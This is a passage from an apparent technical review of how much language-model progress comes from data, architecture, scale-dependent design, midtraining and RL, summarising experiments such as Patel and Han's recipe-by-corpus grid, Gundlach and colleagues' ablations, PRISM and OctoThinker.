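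Taking k from within model families, as the Rosetta Stone paper does, partly answers Whitfill because models in a family share the same software, but it uses a few families to represent the whole industry. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the same idea with Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured capability by the length of software task a model can complete half the time, and got a rate of about 3.5 times a year. They also noticed a flaw in the families, which is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same amount of text. The extra compute therefore went only into more weights, whereas developers normally increase both when they scale up.

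### Compute that developers do not publish

Mertens and colleagues found that compute alone could account for the whole rise in the top score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, between 2023 and early 2025. The best model at the end of that period was GPT-4.5, which was enormous and, by OpenAI's standards, inefficient. GPT-5, released a few months later, is half a unit better on the Rosetta Stone scale. But according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

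That shift is a serious problem for this kind of estimate because benchmark scores include the gains from RL, while the compute figures mostly cover pretraining, since developers publish so little about the rest. If a developer uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining and the analysis counts only the pretraining, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. If the model it replaces had no RL and came out a year earlier, a true annual multiplier of 3 would appear as 6, because the analysis would mistake the added compute for software progress.

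Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in the 2025 dataset, with Grok 4 an exception, but does not argue for the figure. Even if it was right then, it is less likely to hold as developers use more compute for RL. Ho would like to estimate post-training compute separately but concludes that there isn't enough public data.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. In Scher's comparison of two Qwen models released 7.5 months apart, the newer one used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens. Some of the apparent saving in training is therefore passed on to the user as a higher running cost. Scher isn't much worried by this, since any one task usually costs little. Shah replied that the cost does matter for work people currently pay for.

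### Training aimed at benchmarks

If developers train towards particular tests, scores rise without a matching rise in general ability, and the remainder grows. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, because models do generalise to some extent. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues tested for this effect by estimating capabilities separately on benchmarks that a leading developer had publicly reported and on benchmarks that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported set, equivalent to less than three months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large.

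I find this reassuring about narrow cheating but nearly uninformative about targeted training. SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, was in the reported group, and GSO-Bench, which tests making software faster, was in the other. A developer that built thousands of programming environments would raise its scores on both without changing the gap between the groups. The researchers also say the index leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so work aimed at those subjects counts for more than it would on a broader set of tests.

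Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

### What the remainder contains

Several times a year is a reasonable estimate of the total, but the exact number is not reliable. Like the ImageNet formula, these equations have no term for the quality of the training material, so better text, a new optimiser and well-designed RL tasks all raise b.

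The 2024 equation comes closest to a split, since it has separate terms for how much a model gets out of each weight and each token. Most of the gain appeared in the token term, which would fit the view that the remainder is mostly data. But small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to the weight term, and a better training algorithm can also get more out of each token.

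Comparing subjects gives a little more information. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the hardest problems in MATH, the gain over the period shared by all developers rose from 7.5 times to 11 times, and the spread between a developer's more and less efficient models grew from 41 times to 186 times. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Midtraining on a lot of worked algebra, RL on algebra problems, or training on answers copied from a stronger model would each produce that pattern.

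## Pretraining experiments that vary data and model design separately

This remainder is usually called algorithmic progress, which suggests that researchers found better methods. The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the name misleading in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025). Millidge thinks much of the improvement came from training text that better matches the tasks people test, and that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately.

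Millidge's main evidence is that model architectures and training setups have changed little. Alibaba's Qwen3 is nearly the same as Meta's older Llama 2 in both respects but performs far better. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to Qwen3's training data. It was larger than Llama 2's and contained vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2's was mostly ordinary web pages. Millidge names only two recent methods that have had a massive effect, midtraining and RL on tasks with checkable answers, and says both depend heavily on their datasets.

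Gains from better data are also easy to mistake for gains from scale. Developers normally update the corpus when they build a bigger model, so nobody has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's text. Millidge expects such a model to do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark.

This is a judgement from experience, and the Qwen3 comparison can't settle it because the two models also differ in the amount of text and in post-training. Millidge suggested a better test, in which an old and a new model design are each trained separately on old and new data with compute held fixed.

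### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han ran a version of that test in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public text corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

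Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. A fixed budget can go toward a bigger model or more text, so they tried several sizes at each budget and used prediction error on held-out text to find the best one. They also tuned the learning rate for every recipe except OLMo 2, which came with published settings for small models. Because prediction errors are not comparable across corpora, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus.

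At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 corpus had a compute multiplier of 12.0, or 1.51 times a year. Replacing the 2019 model-design recipe with the 2025 recipe had a multiplier of 3.7, or 1.24 times a year. Millidge's bet on datasets therefore looks right at this scale.

The scale is tiny, though. At a common ratio of 20 tokens per weight, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million weights on about six billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has that much text, so the experiment mostly measured the quality of the corpora rather than their size. A run as long as Olmo 3's pretraining would have had to repeat OpenWebText about 600 times, which would have given the larger corpora a further advantage.

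The ranking of the corpora also depended on the test. The Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical papers, program code and court opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han were not surprised, since much of that material may do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions about everyday English. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

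### Why the two gains do not multiply

Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus and found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If better data and better model design helped independently, the gain would be about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because the low ends of their error ranges for the two separate gains combine to about 26-fold, while the high end for the joint gain is about 20-fold.

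Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They fitted an additive model to the 49 scores, giving each recipe and each corpus a fixed number of points, and it explained 88% of the variance. The remaining 12% includes both interactions and noise. This is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because an additive model would explain 96% of the variance in the earlier invented example of four models, even though the interaction supplies nearly a third of the total gain.

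The 88% also describes scores at a single compute budget, whereas a multiplier depends on how much less compute the new model needs to match the old one's score. For a 15-fold gain measured from 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 combination has to match the old one using about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If newer methods help less at smaller budgets, each improvement is worth less once the other has cut the compute. Patel and Han think many gains may depend on scale in this way, and some of OLMo 2's changes do. Very small models also score not far above guessing on multiple-choice questions, which flattens the curve of score against compute at the low end and makes small budgets hard to compare.

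The credit given to data and to the recipe therefore depends on which changes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 baseline, switching to the new corpus first gives a 12-fold saving, and the new recipe then gives a further 1.25-fold. Switching to the new recipe first gives a 3.7-fold saving, and the new corpus then gives a further 4-fold. Data accounts for more of the saving in either order, though only slightly more when the recipe changes first. Averaged over the two orders on a logarithmic scale, data's share (its Shapley share) is about 72%.

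### Design changes that pay off with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and changed only the model and its training method. In one set of experiments, they started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and swapped individual components for alternatives, mostly older ones. They measured the compute needed to reach a given prediction error.

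| Change | What the component does | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block, not after | Keeps numbers in the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the weights | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals within a layer | 1.17× |
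| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Does the normalising | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set the size of adjustments over the run | under 1.05× |

These savings overlap, as the earlier test of four reverted components showed, so multiplying them overstates the total. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, could account for only about 60-fold progress at small scale, even including the switch from the LSTM and other research's estimates for better datasets, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs. The 2024 statistical study of released language models had estimated total progress from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

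Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that became more valuable as training runs grew. One is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29-fold at roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute made it about 2.4 times as large.

The other is a change in how developers divide extra compute between more weights and more text. An influential 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of it into weights, but the 2022 Chinchilla study found that weights and text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much more compute the older rule needs for the same performance, but did not train models to measure it. They estimated that it needs less than ten times as much for most of the range of compute used today, and close to ten times as much at the 2025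 frontier. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two rules are about equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP.

None of the LSTM runs used more than 10¹⁷ FLOP. To compare their result with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about five orders of magnitude further. In the first version of the paper, they estimated 6,930-fold progress. In the revised version, they estimate 3,360-fold, with scale-dependent changes accounting for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. Other reasonable assumptions give totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

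Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes this as "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the advantage might grow at a different rate at larger scales. The two measured points imply that the advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.38, and changing that exponent by 0.1 changes the extrapolated advantage about threefold over five orders of magnitude of compute. Poor settings may also have handicapped the LSTM, since researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs.

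Other estimates allow a partial check of the extrapolation over a shorter range. For the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the revised paper extrapolates a 77-fold advantage. The 2024 statistical study had estimated 60-fold, and another group estimated 20-fold to 50-fold at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The extrapolation looks somewhat high.

The qualitative result is therefore more secure than the total. It also changes what the statistical estimates mean, because part of the apparent yearly progress comes from an old invention giving larger gains as training compute grows. Using the first version's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for models whose training compute grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for models held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and about every thirteen in the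 second, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated how much the gains depend on scale. They credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant twofold compute saving. Forethought cites two later scaling studies that found savings of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

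### How far the results conflict

One experiment seems to credit data and the other architecture, but they cover different changes. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison excludes the switch from the LSTM. They also searched for the best model size for every recipe, which removes any penalty for following the 2020 advice on weights and text. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold figure for model design therefore leaves out both of the changes that dominate the account of Gundlach and colleagues.

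Patel and Han found a larger benefit from the design changes that both teams tested. Their 3.7-fold gain covers more changes than the 1.33-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured between an early and a modern transformer, and their models were much bigger. The larger benefit in bigger models is some evidence that even the modest improvements since 2017 help more at larger sizes, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

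They also measured different kinds of performance. Training on well-written educational pages might greatly improve a model's exam answers but barely improve its predictions of miscellaneous web text. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) that better data therefore reduces prediction error on a fixed corpus only slightly. If so, the 22,000-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain included little data progress, and explaining most of it with architecture doesn't show that data mattered little.

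Some readers drew that conclusion anyway. The first version of the paper left a gap of only about threefold between its total and the 2024 estimate, and a commenter on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* noted that a naive reading would limit data's contribution over eleven years to that factor. A co-author replied that the team did not claim data had to fill the gap and was not explaining capability improvements more broadly. The team ran no experiments on datasets and took its threefold figure for data from a large earlier comparison, in which most common web corpora were within a factor of three of each other at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The creators of one new corpus in that comparison, DCLM-Baseline, reported a tenfold gain, which is close to Patel and Han's figure at a considerably larger scale.

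Byrnes offers a rough check on the total. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training project, matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. This 600-fold fall in cost over seven years reflects cheaper and better-used hardware as well as software. The training text also changed. GPT-2's corpus came from links on Reddit, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected educational corpus. Byrnes would be shocked if the better text weren't playing a major role, but hasn't tried to measure its contribution separately. Running nanochat's code on GPT-2-style text would be a cheap way to do so.

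One critic in the comments pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of their compute, despite following the older advice on weights and text. The critic called this an algorithmic gain without distillation or targeted data, but conceded that no visible algorithm explained it. Byrnes thought it was, if anything, evidence for the role of data. His reading is favoured by the fact that both later families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, trained on the Pile, the corpus that did badly in Patel and Han's experiment.

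Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent design both matter, but that neither fully explains the progress. At the rate Ho considers most likely, ten times a year, software would have become a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and their architectures don't look different enough to explain that. Better data, especially text written by stronger models, could explain much of the difference, but some studies that try to exclude models trained on such text still find very fast progress. Scale-dependent design explains another part, but in the first version of the *On the Origin* paper it gave a total rate of only about 2.2 times a year. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent design.

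### Does filtering matter less for large models?

Patel and Han doubt that their 12-fold gain from data would hold for frontier models. A small model has limited capacity, so each poor page it trains on displaces something useful. A large model has spare capacity, and aggressive filtering leaves so little text that training has to repeat the same pages many times.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this in models trained on images with captions. Keeping only the best 10% of the data helped at small compute budgets, but the advantage shrank as training continued, and the unfiltered data eventually gave better results. By then, the run on filtered data had repeated each example about 32 times.

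For language models, the best filter also becomes looser as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with a filter aimed at a set of benchmark tasks. On one web corpus, the best share of documents to keep was

share kept (%) = 0.006 × C^0.14

where C is the training compute in FLOP. This gives about 3% at 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han's largest budget, and 10% at 10²³. On another corpus the share rose faster, reaching a predicted 30% at 10²³. Extending the formula to 10²⁶ FLOP gives about 26%, so if it still holds there, a developer should throw away about three-quarters of that corpus, where the best small run would throw away 97%.

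Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared training on filtered and unfiltered text. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. They trained models of different sizes for different numbers of steps, repeating the text as often as needed, and measured prediction error on three cleaner collections of text.

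Small models did better with filtered data. Among models with at least 330 million weights, the unfiltered sample beat all five filters once training had gone on long enough. The team also added documents with their words shuffled into random order, and with enough training, large models did better with many of these additions than without them. Shuffled documents still contain information about which words tend to appear together, and a large model can apparently use it while still distinguishing shuffled text from ordinary prose.

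But when Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples, the compute at which unfiltered data overtakes filtered data rose quickly. They project that the full 240-trillion-token crawl would overtake one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They estimate that current frontier pretraining uses about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less. So filtering probably still helps every developer today, though less than in a small experiment. The projection extrapolates a long way from samples of at most ten billion tokens.

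These experiments compared only selections of pages already on the web. Patel and Han's corpora are mostly different selections from Common Crawl, and they tested no synthetic text or text written by hired experts. They also trained no models with RL, although they think RL produced much of the progress of the previous two years. Their 12-fold figure is for better web pages on easy English questions, so it is little evidence about the mathematics and code that developers add at midtraining. Mohri and colleagues also left out synthetic text, and they see two possibilities. If low-quality pages carry useful information, synthetic text would only raise the compute at which unfiltered data gives better results. If those pages mainly help by discouraging the model from memorising the better ones, synthetic text may be the better choice.

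## Experiments on midtraining

Those experiments mostly compared ordinary web pages, not the mathematics and code that developers add at midtraining. Midtraining gives a model both more text and different text, so Liu and colleagues used a control run with the same number of tokens to separate the two effects.

### A control with equal tokens

They trained models of 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, each on 128 billion tokens. The general text was C4, the cleaned web corpus that Gundlach and colleagues also used. In the midtraining runs, they replaced part of the C4 text with other material from some point in training until the end. The five replacements were code, worked mathematics problems, instructions with responses, general-knowledge questions and dialogue, and better-filtered web pages. The control run used only C4.

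A midtrained model and its control have the same number of weights, process the same number of tokens and follow the same learning-rate schedule, so they use the same compute. Apart from random variation, any difference between them comes from the text. If Liu and colleagues had instead compared the code model with its own checkpoint from just before code was added to the training data, they would have attributed to the code everything the model learned from training on another 115 billion tokens.

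Next, they fine-tuned each model on four small datasets and measured its loss on held-out examples, averaging over five random seeds. The table shows the change in loss from the control for the 1-billion-weight model, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Midtraining mix (share that is not C4) | Python code | School mathematics | General instructions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
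| Code (20%) | −0.286 | −0.015 | −0.001 | +0.015 |
| Mathematics (12%) | 0.000 | −0.091 | −0.006 | +0.018 |
| Instructions (5%) | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Questions and dialogue (20%) | 0.000 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Better web pages (20%) | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

A fall of 0.286 in loss means that the model gave the correct next token about a third more probability, on geometric average. Specialised text helped almost entirely in its own subject. The same code lowered the loss on mathematics by only 0.015, and mathematics data lowered the loss by 0.091 on mathematics but not at all on code. Both mixes slightly worsened results on the science questions.

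The general mixes had almost no effect. Even the better-filtered web pages barely changed the losses, but they made up only about 9 billion of the 128 billion tokens.

Liu and colleagues had far more code than mathematics, and they timed each mix so that its data would not repeat. They introduced code after about 13 billion tokens and used roughly 23 billion tokens of it, whereas they introduced mathematics after about 42 billion and used roughly 10 billion. The larger effect of code therefore doesn't mean that code is better training material than mathematics.

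### How much compute the specialised text was worth

The results for the smaller models allow a rough conversion of the benefit of adding code into a compute multiplier. Every run used the same number of tokens, so compute rose in proportion to the number of weights. With code in its mix, the 160-million-weight model reached a loss of 2.134 on Python, while the 1-billion-weight control, trained without code, reached only 2.174 with about six times the compute. The 410-million-weight control reached 2.151, so extra compute had stopped helping, and these results set no upper limit on the multiplier.

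Mathematics data helped much less. The 410-million-weight model scored 1.043 without it and 1.004 with it, while the 1-billion-weight control scored 0.942. Interpolating between the two controls gives a multiplier of about 1.4. This estimate is approximate because Liu and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each size.

Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. They mixed small shares of specialised text into pretraining from the start, then fine-tuned on the same text. To reach the same loss, models without the early mix needed 1.40 times as many pretraining tokens on chemistry, 1.56 times on mathematical proofs and 1.75 times on written music. On proofs, a 1-billion-weight model with the mix beat a 3-billion-weight model without it. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, the mix closed only 23% of the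 gap between the two sizes.

### Why a better starting point helps

Liu and colleagues think midtraining works by giving fine-tuning a better starting point. If a developer trains a model only on web pages and then fine-tunes it on Python, the model predicts Python badly at first, so the gradients are large and the weights move a long way, partly in directions that harm its predictions of English prose. A model that has already trained on some code needs smaller changes. It also learned that code in batches that were mostly web text, so the same updates improved its predictions of prose.

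Their limit on forgetting from the first section makes part of this precise. If the learning rate η is small enough, each fine-tuning step lowers the target loss by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. The target loss cannot fall below its minimum, so the squared gradient lengths, summed over all steps, cannot exceed 2/η times the gap between the starting loss and that minimum. Large squared gradients can damage general ability even when the two gradients don't conflict, and starting from a lower target loss reduces the limit on their sum. The derivation does not prove that midtraining also reduces the conflict.

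The measurements mostly suggest that midtraining reduces forgetting during later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the 1-billion-weight model with mathematics midtraining had a loss on C4 0.116 lower than the control's, so it had forgotten less. Across the experiments, models that improved more on the target also tended to retain more general ability, with a correlation of 0.64. One exception was code midtraining followed by fine-tuning on mathematics, which left the loss on C4 0.024 higher than the control's.

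As a cheap way to predict which mixes would help, the team measured how similar two bodies of text are in the tokens they use:

proximity = 0.4 × cosine similarity + 0.3 × vocabulary overlap + 0.3 × Jensen–Shannon similarity

Cosine similarity compares the two sets of token frequencies and depends mostly on common tokens. Vocabulary overlap is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Jensen–Shannon similarity is high when the two frequency distributions are hard to tell apart. What matters for midtraining is whether the mix is closer to the fine-tuning data than C4 already was:

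proximity advantage = proximity(midtraining mix, target) − proximity(C4, target)

In the 70-million-weight models, this advantage correlated at 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning, and the correlation was weaker in larger models. The measure ignores the order of tokens, so a working Python file would score the same with its tokens shuffled. It can help a developer choose a subject for midtraining, but it can't separate good mathematics text from bad.

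### How much specialised text, and when

Liu and colleagues also tried finishing pretraining on code alone, with no general text, in their two smallest models. For the 160-million-weight model, the loss on Python was 2.314 for the control without code, 2.219 after a switch to pure code and 2.134 with the 20% mix. The loss on C4 was higher than the control's after the switch to pure code and lower with the mix. In the mathematics experiments, the mix again had the lowest loss on the target task, and pure mathematics barely beat the control.

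The mix of code and general text outperformed pure code despite including about half as much code, roughly 23 billion tokens against 45 billion. But the mix started after 13 billion tokens of pretraining and the pure code after 83 billion, so this comparison can't separate the effect of keeping general text from the effect of starting earlier.

The team also varied both when code entered training and its share of the data. An 80% share gave the lowest loss on code when code entered early, but did much worse than a 10% share when code entered after 105 billion tokens. Raising the share did not make up for a later start. Loss was higher with 20% code starting at 63 billion tokens than with 10% starting at 42 billion, and higher still with 30% starting at 84 billion. The two later starts included more code in total, about 13 billion tokens each against 9 billion, so the amount of code can't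 explain the higher loss.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the weights become less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. Part of the reason may be the learning rate, which under their schedule fell from about 85% of its peak at 42 billion tokens to about a third at 84 billion. At the lower rate, the same code would have moved the weights less.

Timing still matters when the amount of specialised text is fixed. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) gave small models one pass over a set of written music and varied how much of it came during pretraining. Models that received all of it after pretraining had the lowest loss on music at first. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had received some of it during pretraining retained more of their ability on music.

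Testing straight after midtraining can therefore favour the wrong recipe. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 124-million-parameter models and reasoning puzzles in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. Before RL, a model trained on puzzle solutions in a separate midtraining stage solved more puzzles than any model that had the same solutions mixed into late pretraining. After RL, the best mixed models solved more. When compared by total compute across all stages, mixing gave higher accuracy at the largest budgets, but a separate midtraining stage did better at intermediate ones.

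### Midtraining on models of 7 to 8 billion weights

Liu and colleagues measured loss on small models, while IBM's researchers, in *PRISM*, measured benchmark scores on released models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights. They prepared three mixes of about 27 billion tokens, each containing general web pages and specialised text, and trained the 8-billion-weight Granite-3.3 on each.

| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Code | Graduate science | HellaSwag (common sense) |
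|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 2.1 | 22.6 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics | 36.4 | 2.8 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 45.0 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 48.8 | 10.6 | 29.1 | 78.1 |

The model in the top row had 27 billion fewer tokens of training, so it is not an equal-token control. But 27 billion tokens is under 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run, so the extra compute can hardly explain a 40-point gain in mathematics. The three mixes are the same size and can be compared directly. Mathematics data hardly changed the code score, but adding code data raised it by eight points. Adding science data raised the science score by ten points, from a baseline no better than guessing on a four-choice test.

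The mathematics score kept rising as data from other subjects was added, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because the added data included long worked reasoning in code and science, which may have taught the model habits that also help in mathematics.

*PRISM* reports gains of about 17 to 30 points in mathematics and 6 to 10 in code across the models in its conference abstract. The full paper covers more models and reports gains of 15 to 40 points in mathematics and 5 to 12 in code. Some of this improvement comes from how the models answer. The original Granite typically used 120 tokens to answer a competition problem, while the midtrained version wrote about 2,250 tokens of working. Nvidia's Nemotron-H rose from 49% to 77% on a set of 500 competition problems after midtraining. On 200 of those problems, with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, it fell from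 67% to 62%. The measured effect of midtraining can apparently depend on whether the prompt already draws out the reasoning.

The claim that midtraining preserved general performance also needs qualifying. With the full mix, Granite's average on six general benchmarks rose from 66.2 to 66.5, but only because its score on school mathematics rose by 18 points. Its average on the other five fell from 68.1 to 64.9. Its ability to use long documents declined much more: after midtraining on mathematics and code in sequences of about 8,000 tokens, its score on a retrieval test with 128,000-token inputs fell from 59 to 6. Averaging its weights with a small share of the original weights and then training briefly on long documents raised the score to 42.

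### What RL added

The IBM team then ran RL on mathematics, code and science problems. RL added 3 to 7 points in mathematics, 6 to 7 in code and 15 to 22 in science for the Granite, Llama and Mistral models (7 to 8 billion parameters) that had received the full midtraining mix. Most of the improvement in mathematics had already come from midtraining.

Skipping midtraining and running the same RL on the original Granite lowered the final scores by about 37 points in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science. RL alone therefore achieved most of Granite's gain in science. Without midtraining, AIME scores stayed near zero for Granite, Llama and Mistral, while Nemotron-H made moderate progress.

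The comparison probably overstates how badly RL works without midtraining. The researchers chose mathematics problems that the midtrained Granite solved exactly once in 16 attempts. Such problems are suitably hard for that model but may be almost impossible for the original one, which might have learned more from easier tasks. They acknowledge that choosing tasks separately for each model would probably have improved the results.

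Changing the midtraining mix had a larger effect than changing the RL tasks. After RL on mathematics and code only, Granite scored 35.5 in science if its midtraining had covered the same two subjects, and 52.9 if its midtraining had also included science. Adding science data raised the science score by 10 points before RL and 17 points after it, so the share of the improvement attributed to that data depends on when it is measured.

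Midtraining changed more than 90% of Granite's weights by at least 1%, whereas RL changed only about 5% of them that much. RL changed the weights by nearly the same amount with or without midtraining, so the size of the update can't explain why RL improved the model so much more after midtraining. The researchers think the difference came from the weights RL started from, but they have not established how.

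### Why RL worked on Qwen and failed on Llama

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of task selection in *OctoThinker*. They ran the same RL on two base models with 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, using a standard set of moderately difficult mathematics problems. Qwen improved substantially, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama improved little and got worse on school mathematics. It typically began with an empty answer box, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

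Neither company has published its pretraining data, so Wang and colleagues couldn't check whether the data caused the difference. Instead they midtrained Llama on 20 billion tokens from one of several mathematics corpora, then ran RL. With FineMath-4plus, a collection of mathematical web pages, Llama improved only slightly and still fell into repetition. With MegaMath-Web-Pro, also drawn from mathematical web pages, the gains from RL were much larger. Both runs used the same number of tokens on the same subject, so neither extra compute nor mathematical content in general can explain the difference, and the quality of the text must have mattered.

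The team next replaced a tenth of the mix with questions and answers. Short solutions taken from web documents made no difference after RL unless the team also added a small amount of instruction data. Long reasoning examples improved the results but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in score and jumps in answer length. The team kept training stable by rewriting the RL prompt and raising the length limit in stages, so the success of RL depended on these changes as well as on midtraining.

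More midtraining also helped, though part of the benefit appeared only after RL. A model with 70 billion tokens of mathematics midtraining scored about the same before RL as one with 100 billion, but the latter did better after RL. *PRISM* found that most gains had levelled off by 15 to 27 billion tokens, using a 3-billion-weight Granite model and testing before RL. The two results may not conflict, since Wang and colleagues would also have seen little benefit beyond 70 billion tokens if they had tested only before RL.

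The final recipe trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more at a falling rate. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 21.7 after the first stage and to 23.5 after the second. After RL, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5 of the same size.

Mathematical midtraining was therefore enough to make Llama respond to RL, but this doesn't show that Qwen became responsive in the same way. A study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoids the problem of released models' hidden training histories by using synthetic data for all three stages. Wang and colleagues also did not train Llama on another 220 billion tokens of ordinary text as a control, and their benchmarks covered only mathematics and science, so they would have missed any loss of general ability.

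About 30% of the text in the short stage, some six billion tokens, consisted of long reasoning examples, many of them from DeepSeek's models. The recipe is therefore partly distillation, and Llama's budget does not include the compute behind DeepSeek's models.

### From these models to the frontier

The largest training run by Liu and colleagues used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Mohri and colleagues estimate that frontier pretraining uses more than 600,000 times as much. The largest model in PRISM had 24 billion weights. Within this range, the benefit does not fade as models grow. Code midtraining lowered the loss on Python by 0.15 for the 70-million-weight model and by 0.29 for the 1-billion-weight model. Baek and colleagues found that the advantage of early music data widened between 300 million and 3 billion weights. The 24-billion-weight Mistral model gained about as much in mathematics as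 the 8-billion-weight Granite model.

Data is a stronger reason than model size to expect smaller gains at the frontier. C4 contains little code, so adding code to it makes a big difference, but a frontier pretraining corpus may already contain plenty. Baek and colleagues tested this kind of overlap on English-to-Japanese translation by varying the amount of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining and measuring the benefit of including translated sentence pairs early. The early pairs lowered the final loss by about 5% when Japanese made up 0.1% of the general text, and by about 2% when it made up 10%.

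Good specialised text is also scarce, so longer runs have to repeat it more often. With 300 million tokens of music, Baek and colleagues found that a 10% share of music worked best in runs under about 30 billion tokens. Past 240 billion, 2% was best, because models trained on larger shares had begun to overfit. Small experiments can therefore be misleading, as Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) show in *Repetition Mismatch*. They looked for the best mix of high-quality Wikipedia articles and web pages for a model with 1.17 billion weights. A trial with a sixteenth of the tokens missed the best proportion by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the supply of Wikipedia text to a sixteenth, so that the model repeated it as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points.

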